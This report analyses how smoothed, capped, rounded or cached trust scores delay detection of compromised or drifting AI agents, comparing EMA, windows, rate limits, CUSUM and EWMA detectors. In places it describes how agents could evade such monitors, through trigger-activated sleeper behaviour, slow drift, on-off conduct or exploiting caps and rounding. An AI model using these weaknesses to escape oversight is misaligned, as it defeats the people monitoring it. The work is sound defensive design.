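# Detecting slow drift and sudden compromise when trust scores are smoothed or rate-limited

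## What trust scores are and why they are smoothed

A trust score is a number that a system keeps for a user, device, sensor or software agent and uses to decide what that party may do. For each action it observes, the system records a piece of evidence, a value from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), and it combines many of these values into the published score. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, the US standards institute's guidance for networks that check every request, describes the usual arrangement, in which a score above a resource's threshold grants access and a lower one leads to refusal or reduced rights, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

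Most systems average the evidence behind a trust score, or limit how far the score can move at once, because single observations are often wrong and cutting off an honest party is harmful. But a score that barely moves after one bad reading also moves late when the party really has changed, and a change that arrives in small enough steps may look like ordinary variation throughout.

### Trust scores and anomaly scores

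An anomaly score differs from a trust score, although the two often appear in the same system. It measures how far one observation is from what is expected, and a high score is bad. *When lookout sees crackle* (2026), a statistical paper on finding outliers, notes that "anomaly" has no broadly accepted definition and starts from Hawkins's 1980 definition, an observation so unlike the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. A common anomaly score is −log f(y), where f is the probability density of normal observations, so rare observations score high.

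An anomaly is not necessarily a problem. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor for robots that compares each new observation with stored ones from normal operation. If even the closest match is poor, the anomaly score passes a threshold, and a slower language model then judges whether the anomaly is dangerous. Unlike an anomaly score, which describes one observation, a trust score describes a party over time and has consequences for that party. A designer can use an anomaly score as evidence for a trust score by reversing it and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1, but the monitor's mistakes then affect the trust score too.

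The most familiar trust scores are those in online marketplaces. A driver's rating at the ride-hailing company Uber is the mean of the last 500 ratings from riders, according to Uber's *How star ratings work*. In Minneapolis–St Paul, the minimum was 4.5 stars out of 5 as of Uber's *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023), and a driver who fell below it was suspended until they completed a course. A single one-star rating lowers a perfect average over 500 ratings by only 0.008. An average that changes this slowly is no use for responding to one grave event, and Uber has a separate rule under which some serious safety incidents can end a driver's access after the first occurrence.

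A sensor network consists of cheap devices that relay and process each other's readings. In *Trustworthy Sensor Networks*, Ganeriwal and Srivastava (2004) proposed that each device watch its neighbours, classify their actions as cooperative or uncooperative, and keep a reputation for each neighbour as a probability distribution. The expected value of that distribution is the trust score, which the device compares with a threshold to decide whether to cooperate with that neighbour. They argued that keeping a history filters out brief problems, such as a radio fault or a fading signal, while a permanently broken sensor is eventually excluded, just as a malicious one is.

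For AI agents, a stray bad reading is often a hallucination, a false output produced without ill intent. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) smooths agents' scores for this reason and isolates an agent when its score drops below a level such as 0.3. It is meant to catch agents that behave well for a long time, build up trust, and turn malicious when a particular trigger appears.

### Four ways of slowing a score

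In this report's running example, an AI agent produces evidence with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10 while it behaves normally, and the system restricts the agent when its trust score falls below 0.70. These numbers are invented for illustration, and anyone building a detector should use measured values instead.

Suppose the agent's trust score is 0.90 and the monitor wrongly records 0 for a harmless action. If the score is just the latest recorded value, it drops to 0 and the agent loses its access.

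The exponential moving average (EMA) moves the score a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new piece of evidence:

s_t = (1 − α)s_(t−1) + αx_t

Here x_t is the evidence for action t and s_t is the score after it. With α = 0.10, the false zero lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.81, and the agent keeps working. The weight of older evidence shrinks geometrically, so the newest reading carries 10% of the weight and one from ten actions earlier carries 3.5%. This method is attractive partly because the system stores only one number per party and no history. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, gives 0.2 as a typical α in industrial monitoring. Conventions differ, which makes it easy to copy a setting the wrong way round. For instance, *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) uses an EMA for its agent score with a parameter ρ equal to 1 − α, so a large ρ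 means the score changes slowly.

A moving window takes the plain mean of the last N actions:

s_t = (x_t + x_(t−1) + … + x_(t−N+1)) / N

Uber's rating uses this kind of window. A window is easy to explain to the person being rated, and a bad reading eventually drops out of it, whereas in an EMA the reading only fades. With N = 20, the false zero lowers the score to 0.855. Each reading counts for more until the window fills, which is why Uber warns new drivers to expect swings over their first 50 to 100 trips.

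Both are averages over past evidence, and how far back each one looks matters. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (Salimitari, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2020) compared an EMA with a mean over the whole history in a simulated network of connected devices. After 50 time slots of an attack, the whole-history mean still did not reflect it. The EMA fell quickly, but it also rose quickly once the attack paused, which an attacker could exploit by alternating good and bad conduct, known as on-off behaviour.

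A rate limit, in the sense used here, caps how far the score may move in one update (it has nothing to do with limits on the number of requests):

s_t = s_(t−1) + max(−r, min(r, x_t − s_(t−1)))

With r = 0.02, the false zero lowers the agent's score by only 0.02. The cap is appealing because it guarantees, without any statistics, that n updates can never move the score by more than nr. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, comes close to this design, with small preset steps, the largest of which is −0.03 per signal. However, the cap discards information about severity, so from a score of 0.90, evidence of 0.85 and evidence of 0 both lower the score to 0.88.

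Decay during inactivity deals with a different worry. Here no new evidence arrives, and the old evidence describes a party that may have changed in the meantime. The score therefore drifts towards a neutral value b:

s(Δ) = b + (s_last − b) · 2^(−Δ/H)

where Δ is the time since the last action and H is the half-life, the time in which the distance to b halves. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sets b at 0.5 and H at 30 days. On those settings the agent in the running example would sink from 0.90 to exactly 0.70 in a month of silence and lose its access the next day, so a designer has to check the half-life against the threshold. Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, a draft internet standard still in progress, recommends half-lives of 30 to 60 days so that an agent cannot bank an old record against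 future authority. The draft is at odds with itself about low scores: one rule forbids any rise without new evidence, and another has a score below the neutral value drift upwards. An implementer must pick one, and the second lets a party with a bad record improve it by waiting.

The table applies the three methods that act on new evidence to the same mistake, with all other evidence held at exactly 0.90.

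| Method | Score after one false zero | Good actions until the score is within 0.01 of 0.90 | Zeros in a row that bring the score below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.00 | 1 | 1 |
| EMA, α = 0.10 | 0.81 | 21 | 3 |
| Window, N = 20 | 0.855 | 20 | 5 |
| Rate limit, r = 0.02 | 0.88 | 1 | 11 |

The last column measures how well each method protects an honest agent from a faulty monitor. It is also the number of worst-possible actions a compromised agent completes before it is restricted, because nothing in the formulas distinguishes the two cases.

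### False alarms and delay

A false alarm is an alarm that occurs when behaviour has not changed, such as a restriction on a normally behaving agent in the running example. Detection delay is the number of actions between the start of a real change and the alarm. The average run length (ARL) is the mean number of observations before an alarm; when there is no change, it is the mean time to a false alarm. The number of false alarms per day also depends on how many actions the agents perform. With a no-change ARL of 10,000 actions, 500 agents that each perform 200 actions a day will set off about ten false alarms daily.

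Without smoothing, the agent in the running example would often fall below the threshold even if the monitor never made a mistake. The threshold of 0.70 is two standard deviations below the agent's mean. If the evidence follows a normal distribution, 2.3% of the agent's ordinary actions fall below the threshold, which gives an ARL of 44. The true ARL is probably lower, because evidence cannot exceed 1 and a distribution with this mean and spread therefore has to stretch towards the low end. A beta distribution (a standard model for values between 0 and 1) puts 5.3% of actions below the threshold, which gives an ARL of 19.

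Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would raise the ARL on the normal model to about 740, but behaviour would have to become worse before the system reacted. Normal and changed behaviour overlap, so any rule that raises fewer false alarms needs more extreme evidence, or more of it, and takes longer to detect a party that has changed. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this trade-off on a single simulated run in which the mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With an alarm threshold of 2, the detector caught the shift 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have caught the shift much sooner, but it had already raised a false alarm at observation 112.

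How steep the exchange is depends on the size of the change. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review a lower limit on delay that holds for every possible detector when the ARL is long:

delay ≥ ln(ARL) / I

I measures how different the evidence looks before and after the change. For normally distributed evidence whose mean shifts by d standard deviations, I = d²/2. If the shift is half a standard deviation, an ARL of 1,000 means a delay of at least about 55 observations, and an ARL of 10,000 means at least about 74. For a shift of five standard deviations, both minimum delays are below one observation, so a good detector can respond to the first or second bad action and still almost never raise a false alarm about an honest party. Reducing false alarms therefore adds delay almost entirely to the detection of small changes.

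That formula gives a minimum, and many rules far exceed it. In JMP's example, a chart that looks at one observation at a time takes 44 observations on average to signal a lasting shift of one standard deviation. Adding tests to the chart cuts this to 10 but greatly raises the false alarm rate. Charts that carry past data forward, such as CUSUM, also need about 10. Past data can therefore speed up detection or slow it down, depending on how the system uses it.

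### Two threats

The agent in the running example faces two threats. The first is a sudden compromise, in which its mean evidence falls at once from 0.90 to 0.40, the shift of five standard deviations from the calculation above. This might happen when someone steals its credentials or when the trigger that Li and colleagues describe appears.

In the second, a slow drift, mean evidence falls by 0.001 per action. Each step is a hundredth of a standard deviation, so comparing consecutive actions doesn't reveal the drift. The mean passes 0.70 after 200 actions and reaches 0.40 after 500, the same level it reached after one action in the sudden compromise.

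A rule designed to catch sudden compromise can handle slow drift worse than a plain rule does. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a policy that cuts an agent's authority immediately when a combined readiness score drops by more than 0.10 in one interval. After an abrupt fall, the agent held more authority than its readiness justified for an average of 0.8 of the 20 intervals of degradation. When they spread the same fall over 5 to 20 intervals, the average rose to between 15.9 and 18.9 intervals. With a slower policy, which waits for three low readings in a row before reducing authority, it was about 10 intervals on the gradual falls. The traces were synthetic, but the failure follows from the rule itself, which reduces authority only after a large drop in a single interval.

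A system that looks for drift by comparing new evidence with a party's past behaviour can miss it if the baseline, its estimate of normal behaviour, drifts too. NIST gives the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, and whose account sets off an alert when the number suddenly exceeds 100. Here the baseline is 20 to 30 records. If the daily count rose from 30 by one record a week, it would take more than a year to pass 100, and a baseline computed from recent weeks would rise with it. Freezing the baseline avoids this but causes false alarms whenever the officer's duties legitimately change.

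A designer needs to know which combinations of score, baseline and detector catch both slow drift and sudden compromise, how many honest parties each combination restricts by mistake, and how much harm occurs before the alarm.

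## Calculating the delay and the information lost to smoothing

A designer can calculate the delay that smoothing adds from the update formula, before collecting any data. The calculations below apply each smoother to a sudden fall in mean evidence, from μ0 to μ1, and then to a steady drift of m per action. The section then covers how much of the original evidence a detector could still recover from the published score.

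### Response to a sudden fall

Suppose the score has settled at μ0 when the mean evidence drops to μ1. On average, each EMA update closes a fraction α of the gap between the score and μ1, which leaves a fraction 1 − α. After t actions the average score is

s_t = μ1 + (μ0 − μ1)(1 − α)^t

Wieringa (1998), in *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data*, gives an equivalent expression for EMA charts in factories. Setting s_t equal to the restriction threshold θ and solving for t gives the delay, which the designer rounds up to a whole action:

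t = ln((θ − μ1) / (μ0 − μ1)) / ln(1 − α)

In the running example's sudden compromise (from 0.90 to 0.40, with a threshold of 0.70), the score crosses the threshold when its gap from 0.40 shrinks to 60% of its original size. This takes 5 actions with α = 0.10 and 26 with α = 0.02. These figures describe the average path. With α = 0.10, noise in the evidence gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.023, so most crossings happen on the fifth or sixth action.

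A moving window falls in a straight line, because after t actions t of its N readings come from the compromised agent. With N = 50 the score loses 0.01 per action and reaches 0.70 after 20 actions. A rate limit of r = 0.01 produces exactly the same path in this case. The two differ when the failure is milder or more severe, as the table shows. (The last column is the slow drift of 0.001 per action, and all figures ignore noise.)

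| Method | Fall to 0.60 | Fall to 0.40 | Fall to 0 | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA, α = 0.10 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 209 |
| EMA, α = 0.02 | 55 | 26 | 13 | 249 |
| Window, N = 50 | 34 | 20 | 12 | 225 |
| Rate limit, r = 0.01 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 200 |

*Actions until the score reaches 0.70 or less*

Under the rate limit, the response takes 20 actions whether the agent has become mediocre or is doing the worst thing possible every time. This is a weakness in a security control because worse behavior presumably does more damage per action.

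Comparing an EMA with a window is only fair if both remove the same amount of noise. For independent evidence, they do when α = 2/(N + 1), so a window of 50 corresponds to α of about 0.039. In the sudden compromise, an EMA with that setting reaches 0.70 after 13 actions, while the window takes 20, because the EMA gives the newest readings the most weight. The window is quicker only for falls that end just below the threshold. If mean evidence drops to 0.69, the window reaches 0.70 in 48 actions and the EMA takes about 77.

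### Response to a steady drift

Now let the mean evidence fall by m per action. Call the gap between the EMA and the current mean L. Each action widens the gap by m, and the update then closes a fraction α of it, leaving (1 − α)(L + m). The gap stops growing when this equals L, which gives

L = m(1 − α)/α

With m = 0.001 and α = 0.10, the score ends up 0.009 above the agent's true mean. Dividing this gap by m gives a lag of (1 − α)/α actions, which is 9 for α = 0.10 and 49 for α = 0.02 at any drift rate. A window of N actions lags by (N − 1)/2 actions.

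Noise makes the rate-limited score lag, even though the cap of 0.01 per action is ten times the speed of the drift. When the cap is much smaller than the ordinary variation in the evidence, nearly every update moves the score by the full 0.01, up or down, and the score's net movement depends only on how many updates go each way. For normally distributed evidence with standard deviation σ, a capped score then behaves roughly like an EMA with α = 0.8r/σ, where r is the cap. In the running example, α is 0.08 and the lag is about 12 actions. The capped score also follows the median of the evidence instead of the mean, so an agent that behaves perfectly 60% of the time and terribly otherwise can approach a perfect score.

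These lags are all small, and the published score stays close to the agent's true mean throughout. At action 100, the EMA with α = 0.10 is 0.809 and the true mean is 0.80. The system still does not restrict the agent until about action 209, because the true mean takes 200 actions to fall to 0.70 and smoothing adds about 9 more.

A rough measure of harm is the amount by which the agent's mean evidence falls below 0.90, summed over every action before the restriction. The sudden compromise scores 2.5 (five actions, each 0.5 below normal). The slow drift scores 21.9, and it would still have scored 20.1 if the system had used no smoothing and compared the true mean with the threshold. Raising α therefore does very little against drift.

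Moving the alarm closer to normal behaviour helps far more. Montana State University's course notes, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, give the long-run standard deviation of an EMA of independent observations as σ√(α/(2 − α)). With α = 0.10 that is 0.023, so the threshold of 0.70 is almost nine standard deviations below the agent's usual score. An alarm set three standard deviations below, at 0.831, would go off about 78 actions into the drift, when the harm would be 3.1. It could prompt an investigation without restricting anyone. This calculation assumes that the reference stays fixed at 0.90. If the baseline followed the drift, the alarm limit would fall too.

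Some drifts never reach the permission threshold. If the agent's evidence slides to 0.71 and stays there, its score does the same, and the agent keeps its access permanently.

### What a detector can recover from the score

People often object to smoothing on the grounds that it throws information away. For an EMA this is false. Rearranging the update formula gives

x_t = (s_t − (1 − α)s_(t−1)) / α

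Anyone who knows α and has every score at full precision can recover every piece of evidence. If the score goes from 0.90 to 0.81 with α = 0.10, the evidence was (0.81 − 0.90 × 0.90)/0.10 = 0, the false zero of the earlier example. A detector that applied this formula first would perform exactly as well as one that sees the evidence directly.

A window is harder to invert. The change in its score depends on both the reading that enters and the one that drops out, so x_t = x_(t−N) + N(s_t − s_(t−1)). This works for someone who has recorded the scores since the window began to fill. Anyone who starts later lacks the first N readings, and the uncertainty about them carries into every later estimate.

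Information disappears when the system caps, rounds or caches the score.

When a capped score falls by the maximum step, r, an observer learns only that the evidence was at least r below the previous score. With r = 0.01 and a score of 0.90, the score moves by the full r, up or down, on 92% of the normal agent's actions. The capped score is therefore close to a stream of single bits, each recording whether the evidence was above or below a cut-off.

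Xie and Cardone (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Parametric Models With 1-Bit Measurements*, derived the minimum detection delay for such a stream. It is still approximately ln(ARL)/I, but I now measures the difference between normal and changed behaviour that remains in the bits, and depends on the cut-off. They also proposed a detector that estimates the changed behaviour from recent bits and moves the cut-off to where the bits are most informative. They proved that its delay approaches the minimum as the ARL grows.

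In the running example, their formula gives a moderate loss for small changes. For a lasting fall of half a standard deviation and an ARL of 1,000, the minimum delay is about 55 actions with full evidence and about 87 with single bits and the best cut-off. The loss is proportionally much larger for the sudden compromise. Xie and Cardone show that a CUSUM that adds up log-likelihood ratios (the log of how much more probable each observation is after the change than before it) keeps its ARL above 1,000 with an alarm threshold of ln(1,000), even if the cut-off moves in response to earlier data. With the full evidence, this CUSUM usually raises the alarm on the first compromised action. With only the direction in which the capped score moved, it needs eight actions, which is still faster than waiting 20 actions for the capped score to reach 0.70.

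Some changes don't show up in the bits at all. Xie and Cardone point out that if the cut-off is at the mean of a normal distribution, half of the observations fall on each side, whatever the spread. If an agent's evidence became much more erratic but its median stayed the same, a tightly capped score would barely change.

Research on censored data, in which an instrument records only that a value lies beyond some limit, leads to similar conclusions. *Process Control with Highly Left Censored Data* (2018) found that severe censoring leaves little information about a change in each sample, and that a standard Shewhart chart then raises many false alarms. A sensor can also withhold readings to save power. *Quickest Change Detection with a Censoring Sensor in the Minimax Setting* (2014) showed that the best such sensor withholds readings whose likelihood ratio falls within a single interval,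 chosen to preserve as much of the difference between normal and changed behaviour as possible. A cap on the trust score is not chosen this way, and it makes extreme readings harder to tell from mild ones, even though the extreme ones are the strongest evidence of a compromise.

**Rounding.** Suppose the system publishes an EMA to two decimal places. Each published score can be off by 0.005, and the inversion formula magnifies the error by dividing by α. The error in the recovered evidence can be as large as

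0.005(2 − α)/α

With α = 0.10 this is 0.095, nearly one standard deviation of the agent's normal evidence. The typical error is about 0.04. A sudden compromise, which lowers the evidence by 0.5, still stands out clearly.

With α = 0.02, the maximum error is 0.495 and the method no longer works for single actions. If the published score falls from 0.90 to 0.89, which happens routinely, the formula returns evidence of 0.40, which equals the compromised agent's mean. Two decimals is a realistic format because *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an early draft standard for AI agents' identities and trust scores, requires at least two decimal places and so permits exactly two.

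Rounding interferes much less with detecting slow changes, because an error that raises one recovered value lowers the next. Averaged over 20 actions, the recovered evidence is off by at most 0.01 with α = 0.10 and 0.03 with α = 0.02.

All this assumes that the system rounds only the score it publishes. Storing the rounded score and updating from it is a worse mistake, because small changes are lost. With α = 0.02 and a stored score of 0.90, evidence of 0.66 should lower the score to 0.8952, which rounds back to 0.90. An agent that produced 0.66 every time would keep its score of 0.90 forever. The simple fix is to store the score at full precision and round it only for display.

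**Caching.** A service that caches the score and refreshes it every c actions adds up to c − 1 actions to the delay. With c = 20, a restriction that would otherwise come 5 actions into a sudden compromise comes after 5 to 24 actions. Expiry times for cached scores limit this delay.

Caching also merges the evidence between refreshes. Given two full-precision EMA scores c actions apart, a detector can recover only a weighted average of the c readings between them. With α = 0.10 and c = 10, this average keeps about 92% of the information about a lasting change, but less about a single terrible action. A reading of 0 is nine standard deviations below the agent's mean, but it appears in the average of ten as a dip of 1.6 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on how long before the refresh it happened.

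Updates may also get lost in transit. *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) analysed a CUSUM whose readings wait in a queue and sometimes get lost, and found that both the readings and any shift in how often transmissions succeed provide information about a change. A monitor should therefore log a missing update as missing. Filling the gap with the last known score hides shifts in the transmission success rate and makes the agent look steadier than it is.

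### Dependence between successive scores

Feeding even a full-precision EMA directly into a standard detector causes problems because neighbouring scores share almost all of their evidence, which makes them autocorrelated. If the evidence is independent from one action to the next, scores k actions apart have a correlation of (1 − α)^k. With α = 0.10, the correlation is 0.90 for neighbouring scores and 0.35 for scores ten actions apart. Wieringa shows that an EMA of independent data is equivalent to a first-order autoregressive series, or AR(1), in which each value equals a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise.

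The usual alarm limits assume that observations are independent. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, note that when they are not, it is wrong to calculate the average run length (ARL) in the standard way, as one divided by the chance of an alarm on each observation. Studies seem at first to disagree about the direction of the error. Nguyen, Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart*, warn that ignoring autocorrelation inflates the false alarm rate. Wieringa finds that a Shewhart chart gives fewer false alarms on autocorrelated data than on independent data, and is slower to detect real shifts.

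Where the limit falls depends on how the designer estimates the standard deviation. Wieringa uses the true long-run standard deviation of the series. A common shortcut in quality control estimates it from the differences between neighbouring values, but neighbouring EMA scores differ very little, so the estimate is too low. With α = 0.10, it is less than a third of the true value. A limit meant to be three standard deviations below the mean is then less than one below it, and 17% of a normal agent's scores fall below the limit.

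Detectors that accumulate deviations are prone to false alarms on smoothed scores even when the standard deviation is right. The variance of a long sum of these scores is (2 − α)/α times what it would be for independent values with the same spread, or 19 times with α = 0.10. A CUSUM with textbook settings would flag this ordinary variation as a change. Rules based on runs fail as well, and Montana State University tells its students not to apply them to EMA charts. One such rule flags a long run of points on the same side of the mean, but neighbouring scores at this α fall on the same side 86% of the time, compared with 50% for independent observations.

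The natural remedy is to predict each score from the previous one and chart the prediction errors, known as residuals. However, Wieringa found that residuals charts do badly when autocorrelation is positive, unless it is extremely strong. Larsen and colleagues explain that the chart has a good chance of catching a shift on the first observation, but the predictions then adapt to the new level and the residuals shrink.

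That finding does not carry over to smoothed scores, because the shift enters at a different point. In those studies the whole autocorrelated series jumps to a new level at once, whereas when an agent is compromised, the evidence jumps and the score follows gradually. The residual of the score is then α(x_t − μ0), the deviation of the evidence multiplied by a constant, and it shows the full shift on every action for as long as the compromise lasts. Charting the residuals of an EMA is therefore equivalent to using the inversion formula.

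The discouraging result does apply when the evidence itself is autocorrelated, which is likely for agents. An agent stuck on one difficult task may produce a run of mediocre evidence even though nothing is wrong. Larsen and colleagues explain that successive observations become correlated whenever sampling is faster than a disturbance takes to fade, so scoring every small action makes the problem worse. Inverting the score cannot remove this correlation, so the designer has to model it or set the alarm limits from long records of normal behaviour. Either approach slows detection. Wieringa's modified residuals chart, designed for autocorrelated data, took 67 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation when the correlation between successive observations was 0.9, compared with about 44 for an ordinary chart of independent observations.

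### Averages over several dimensions

Many trust scores combine several assessments. For example, a score could be the unweighted mean of five parts: identity checks, permission use, accuracy, data handling and reports from other agents. Suppose each part normally has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the restriction threshold is again 0.70.

If the data handling score drops to 0 and the other parts stay normal, the overall score settles at 0.72 and the agent keeps its access. No single part can trigger a restriction on its own, because each has a weight of 20% and it would need more than (0.90 − 0.70)/0.90, or about 22%.

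Hood warns issuers of trust scores that in a linear average any dimension can substitute for any other, and recommends formulas in which a low value on a critical dimension dominates. The choice of formula needs checking with numbers, because the geometric mean (here the fifth root of the product of the parts), a popular alternative, falls sharply only when a part is near zero.

| Value of the failing part | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
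|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

With the geometric mean, a part has to fall below 0.26 before the agent loses access. The minimum responds to every failure, but it also responds to random dips in any part. If the parts vary independently and follow normal distributions, the lowest of the five is below 0.70 on 11% of a normal agent's actions. Smoothing each part before taking the minimum removes most of these dips.

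Averaging also slows down a detector that uses the composite. Averaging five independent parts reduces the noise, but it reduces a fall in one part by more, so I drops to a fifth of its value. For a fall of half a standard deviation in one part and an ARL of 1,000, the minimum delay rises from 55 actions to 276. With five separate detectors, each would need an ARL of about 5,000 to keep the total number of false alarms the same, and the minimum delay would be 68 actions.

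The comparison reverses when all five parts decline together. A detector on the composite can then find the change in as few as 11 actions, because averaging reduces the noise but not the shift. If resources allow, a designer should run detectors on both the parts and the composite, and divide the allowed false alarms between them.

The same issue arises in sensor networks when a change affects only some of the sensors. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a review of the field, describes a method that runs a CUSUM at each sensor and adds the results. In theory, its performance approaches that of a detector with access to all the data as false alarms become very rare, but at practical false alarm rates, noise from the unaffected sensors degrades it. Performance improves if each sensor reports only when its own CUSUM exceeds a threshold, which suppresses that noise. The same approach would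 work for the parts of a trust score.

### Evidence for detectors, scores for people

In practice, detectors should run on the unsmoothed evidence, and people should be shown the smoothed score. Detection in industrial control systems already works this way. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) compares two detectors for falsified sensor readings, one that judges each measurement alone and a CUSUM. Both start from the difference between the sensor reading and a model's prediction at each step. The CUSUM already accumulates these differences over time, with an allowance and threshold chosen for a required false alarm rate, and smoothing them first would only upset that tuning.

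People need the score for other reasons. It is steady enough to explain to the owner of an agent and to write into a policy, whereas the raw evidence of a perfectly good agent dips below 0.70 every few dozen actions. Recovered evidence is no easier to read. Larsen and colleagues list poor interpretability as the first drawback of residuals charts. So the system should write each piece of evidence to a log, with its time and its separate parts, before any smoothing, and should compute the score and the detectors' statistics from that log independently. (Evidence that consists only of yes-or-no ratings needs a detector designed for such data.)

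Sometimes only the score is available, for example because another organisation issues it. The analyst can start by asking the issuer for α and more decimal places, then use the inversion formula to recover the evidence from the scores. If the issuer keeps α secret, fitting an AR(1) model to a period of normal scores gives an estimate, since the fitted coefficient is close to 1 − α when the evidence is independent.

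If the scores are rounded, averages of the recovered evidence over 10 or 20 actions are more reliable than single values. The alarm limits should come from values recovered in the same way during normal operation. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes that, in general, a chart acts on recorded values, so measurement error can change its false alarms and run lengths even when the process stays the same. Recovered evidence is also unlikely to follow a normal distribution. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) notes that a CUSUM's actual average run length (ARL) can then be quite different from what was intended, and sets the limits by repeatedly resampling the recorded data.

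For a capped score, the detector can treat each update as a single bit and add up log-likelihood ratios as described above. For a composite score, Hood recommends that issuers publish the parts alongside the total, and a buyer can require this. If the parts are unavailable, the buyer can set an alarm threshold based on the noise in the composite. With five independent parts and an EMA of α = 0.10, the smoothed composite has a standard deviation of about 0.01. An alarm at 0.87 would eventually catch any single part that fell by more than about 0.15 and stayed there, long before the composite neared 0.70.

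## Choosing detectors for sudden falls, small lasting falls and steady drift

A detector reads the unsmoothed evidence and decides when to raise an alarm. It is convenient to measure each piece of evidence by how far it lies below normal, in standard deviations. For the running example that deviation is

y_t = (0.90 − x_t) / 0.10

so evidence of 0.70 gives 2, perfect evidence gives −1, and large positive values are bad. The sudden compromise raises the mean of y from 0 to 5. The slow drift raises it by 0.01 per action.

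### Three basic rules

The Shewhart rule raises an alarm when a single deviation exceeds a fixed limit, commonly 3 standard deviations. It uses no earlier deviations, so 50 slightly poor actions in a row count for no more than one.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds the deviations up:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + y_t − k)

CUSUM alarms when the sum S_t exceeds h. It subtracts the allowance k at every step, so the sum falls towards zero while behaviour is normal and rises once the mean deviation exceeds k. The floor at zero stops a long good record from building up credit.

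An EWMA chart uses an exponential moving average as a detector and bases its alarm limits on the average's noise instead of a permission threshold. EWMA is industrial statisticians' term for what this report otherwise calls an EMA. The alarm at 0.831 in the previous section, three standard deviations of the smoothed score below 0.90, came from an EWMA chart. With α = 1, the chart uses only the latest score and becomes the Shewhart rule.

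A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, applies Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM charts to the same 15 simulated readings, whose mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. No reading crosses the Shewhart limit. The EWMA chart (α = 0.2) alarms on the tenth reading and the CUSUM chart (k = 0.5, h = 5) on the twelfth.

The CUSUM also gives a rough estimate of the change's size. If the sum, S, has been above zero for N readings when it alarms, the mean deviation over those readings is about k + S/N. For the textbook's data, this estimate is 1.0 standard deviations, which is too low because the sum had left zero by chance six readings before the change. In a case like this, an investigator who takes the last zero as the start of a compromise would date it too early.

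A CUSUM differs most from an average when the record is long. Suppose a monitor scores each turn of a long conversation with an AI model, and after 100 turns with a mean of 0.90 the scores drop to 0.60. Ten turns later, the average for the whole conversation is still 0.87, and it would take 200 bad turns to lower it to 0.70. The CUSUM gains 2.5 per bad turn and passes the threshold of 5 on the third.

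### How long each rule takes

Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated average run lengths for independent, normally distributed observations. The table gives the mean number of observations before an alarm for charts with similar false alarm rates.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Mean evidence in the running example | Shewhart, limit 3.09 | EWMA, α = 0.40 | EWMA, α = 0.10 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
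|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 0.90 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 201 | 71.2 | 31.3 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 54.6 | 14.3 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 7.26 | 3.52 | 4.36 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2.15 | 2.02 | 2.87 | 2.57 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.94 | 1.69 |

These charts detect shifts in both directions. A trust system usually needs to detect only falls, and a CUSUM that does only this raises half as many false alarms, about one every 930 actions with the same settings.

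Memory helps a detector catch small changes much sooner, with little added delay for large ones. If the agent slips to 0.85 and stays there, the Shewhart rule needs 201 actions on average to detect the change, while the CUSUM needs 38. In the sudden compromise, the CUSUM is slower by less than one action.

Whether the memory is a CUSUM or an EWMA matters much less. Lucas and Saccucci found little practical difference and suggested choosing on other grounds, such as which chart the staff already use. Srivastava and Wu (1993), in *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures*, found the EWMA less efficient, but only analysed very long no-change ARLs. Their result is a mild reason to prefer the CUSUM for a system that has thousands of agents and can tolerate few false alarms. (The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure resembles a CUSUM, but sums the evidence over every possible start of the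 change instead of using the most likely one.)

A moving window is a poorer detector than either. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) compared windows with EWMA charts at the same false alarm rate, and the EWMA charts were faster for every size of shift. Averaging the window's output a second time made detection even slower. If an alarm is too noisy, a designer should therefore raise its limit before adding more smoothing.

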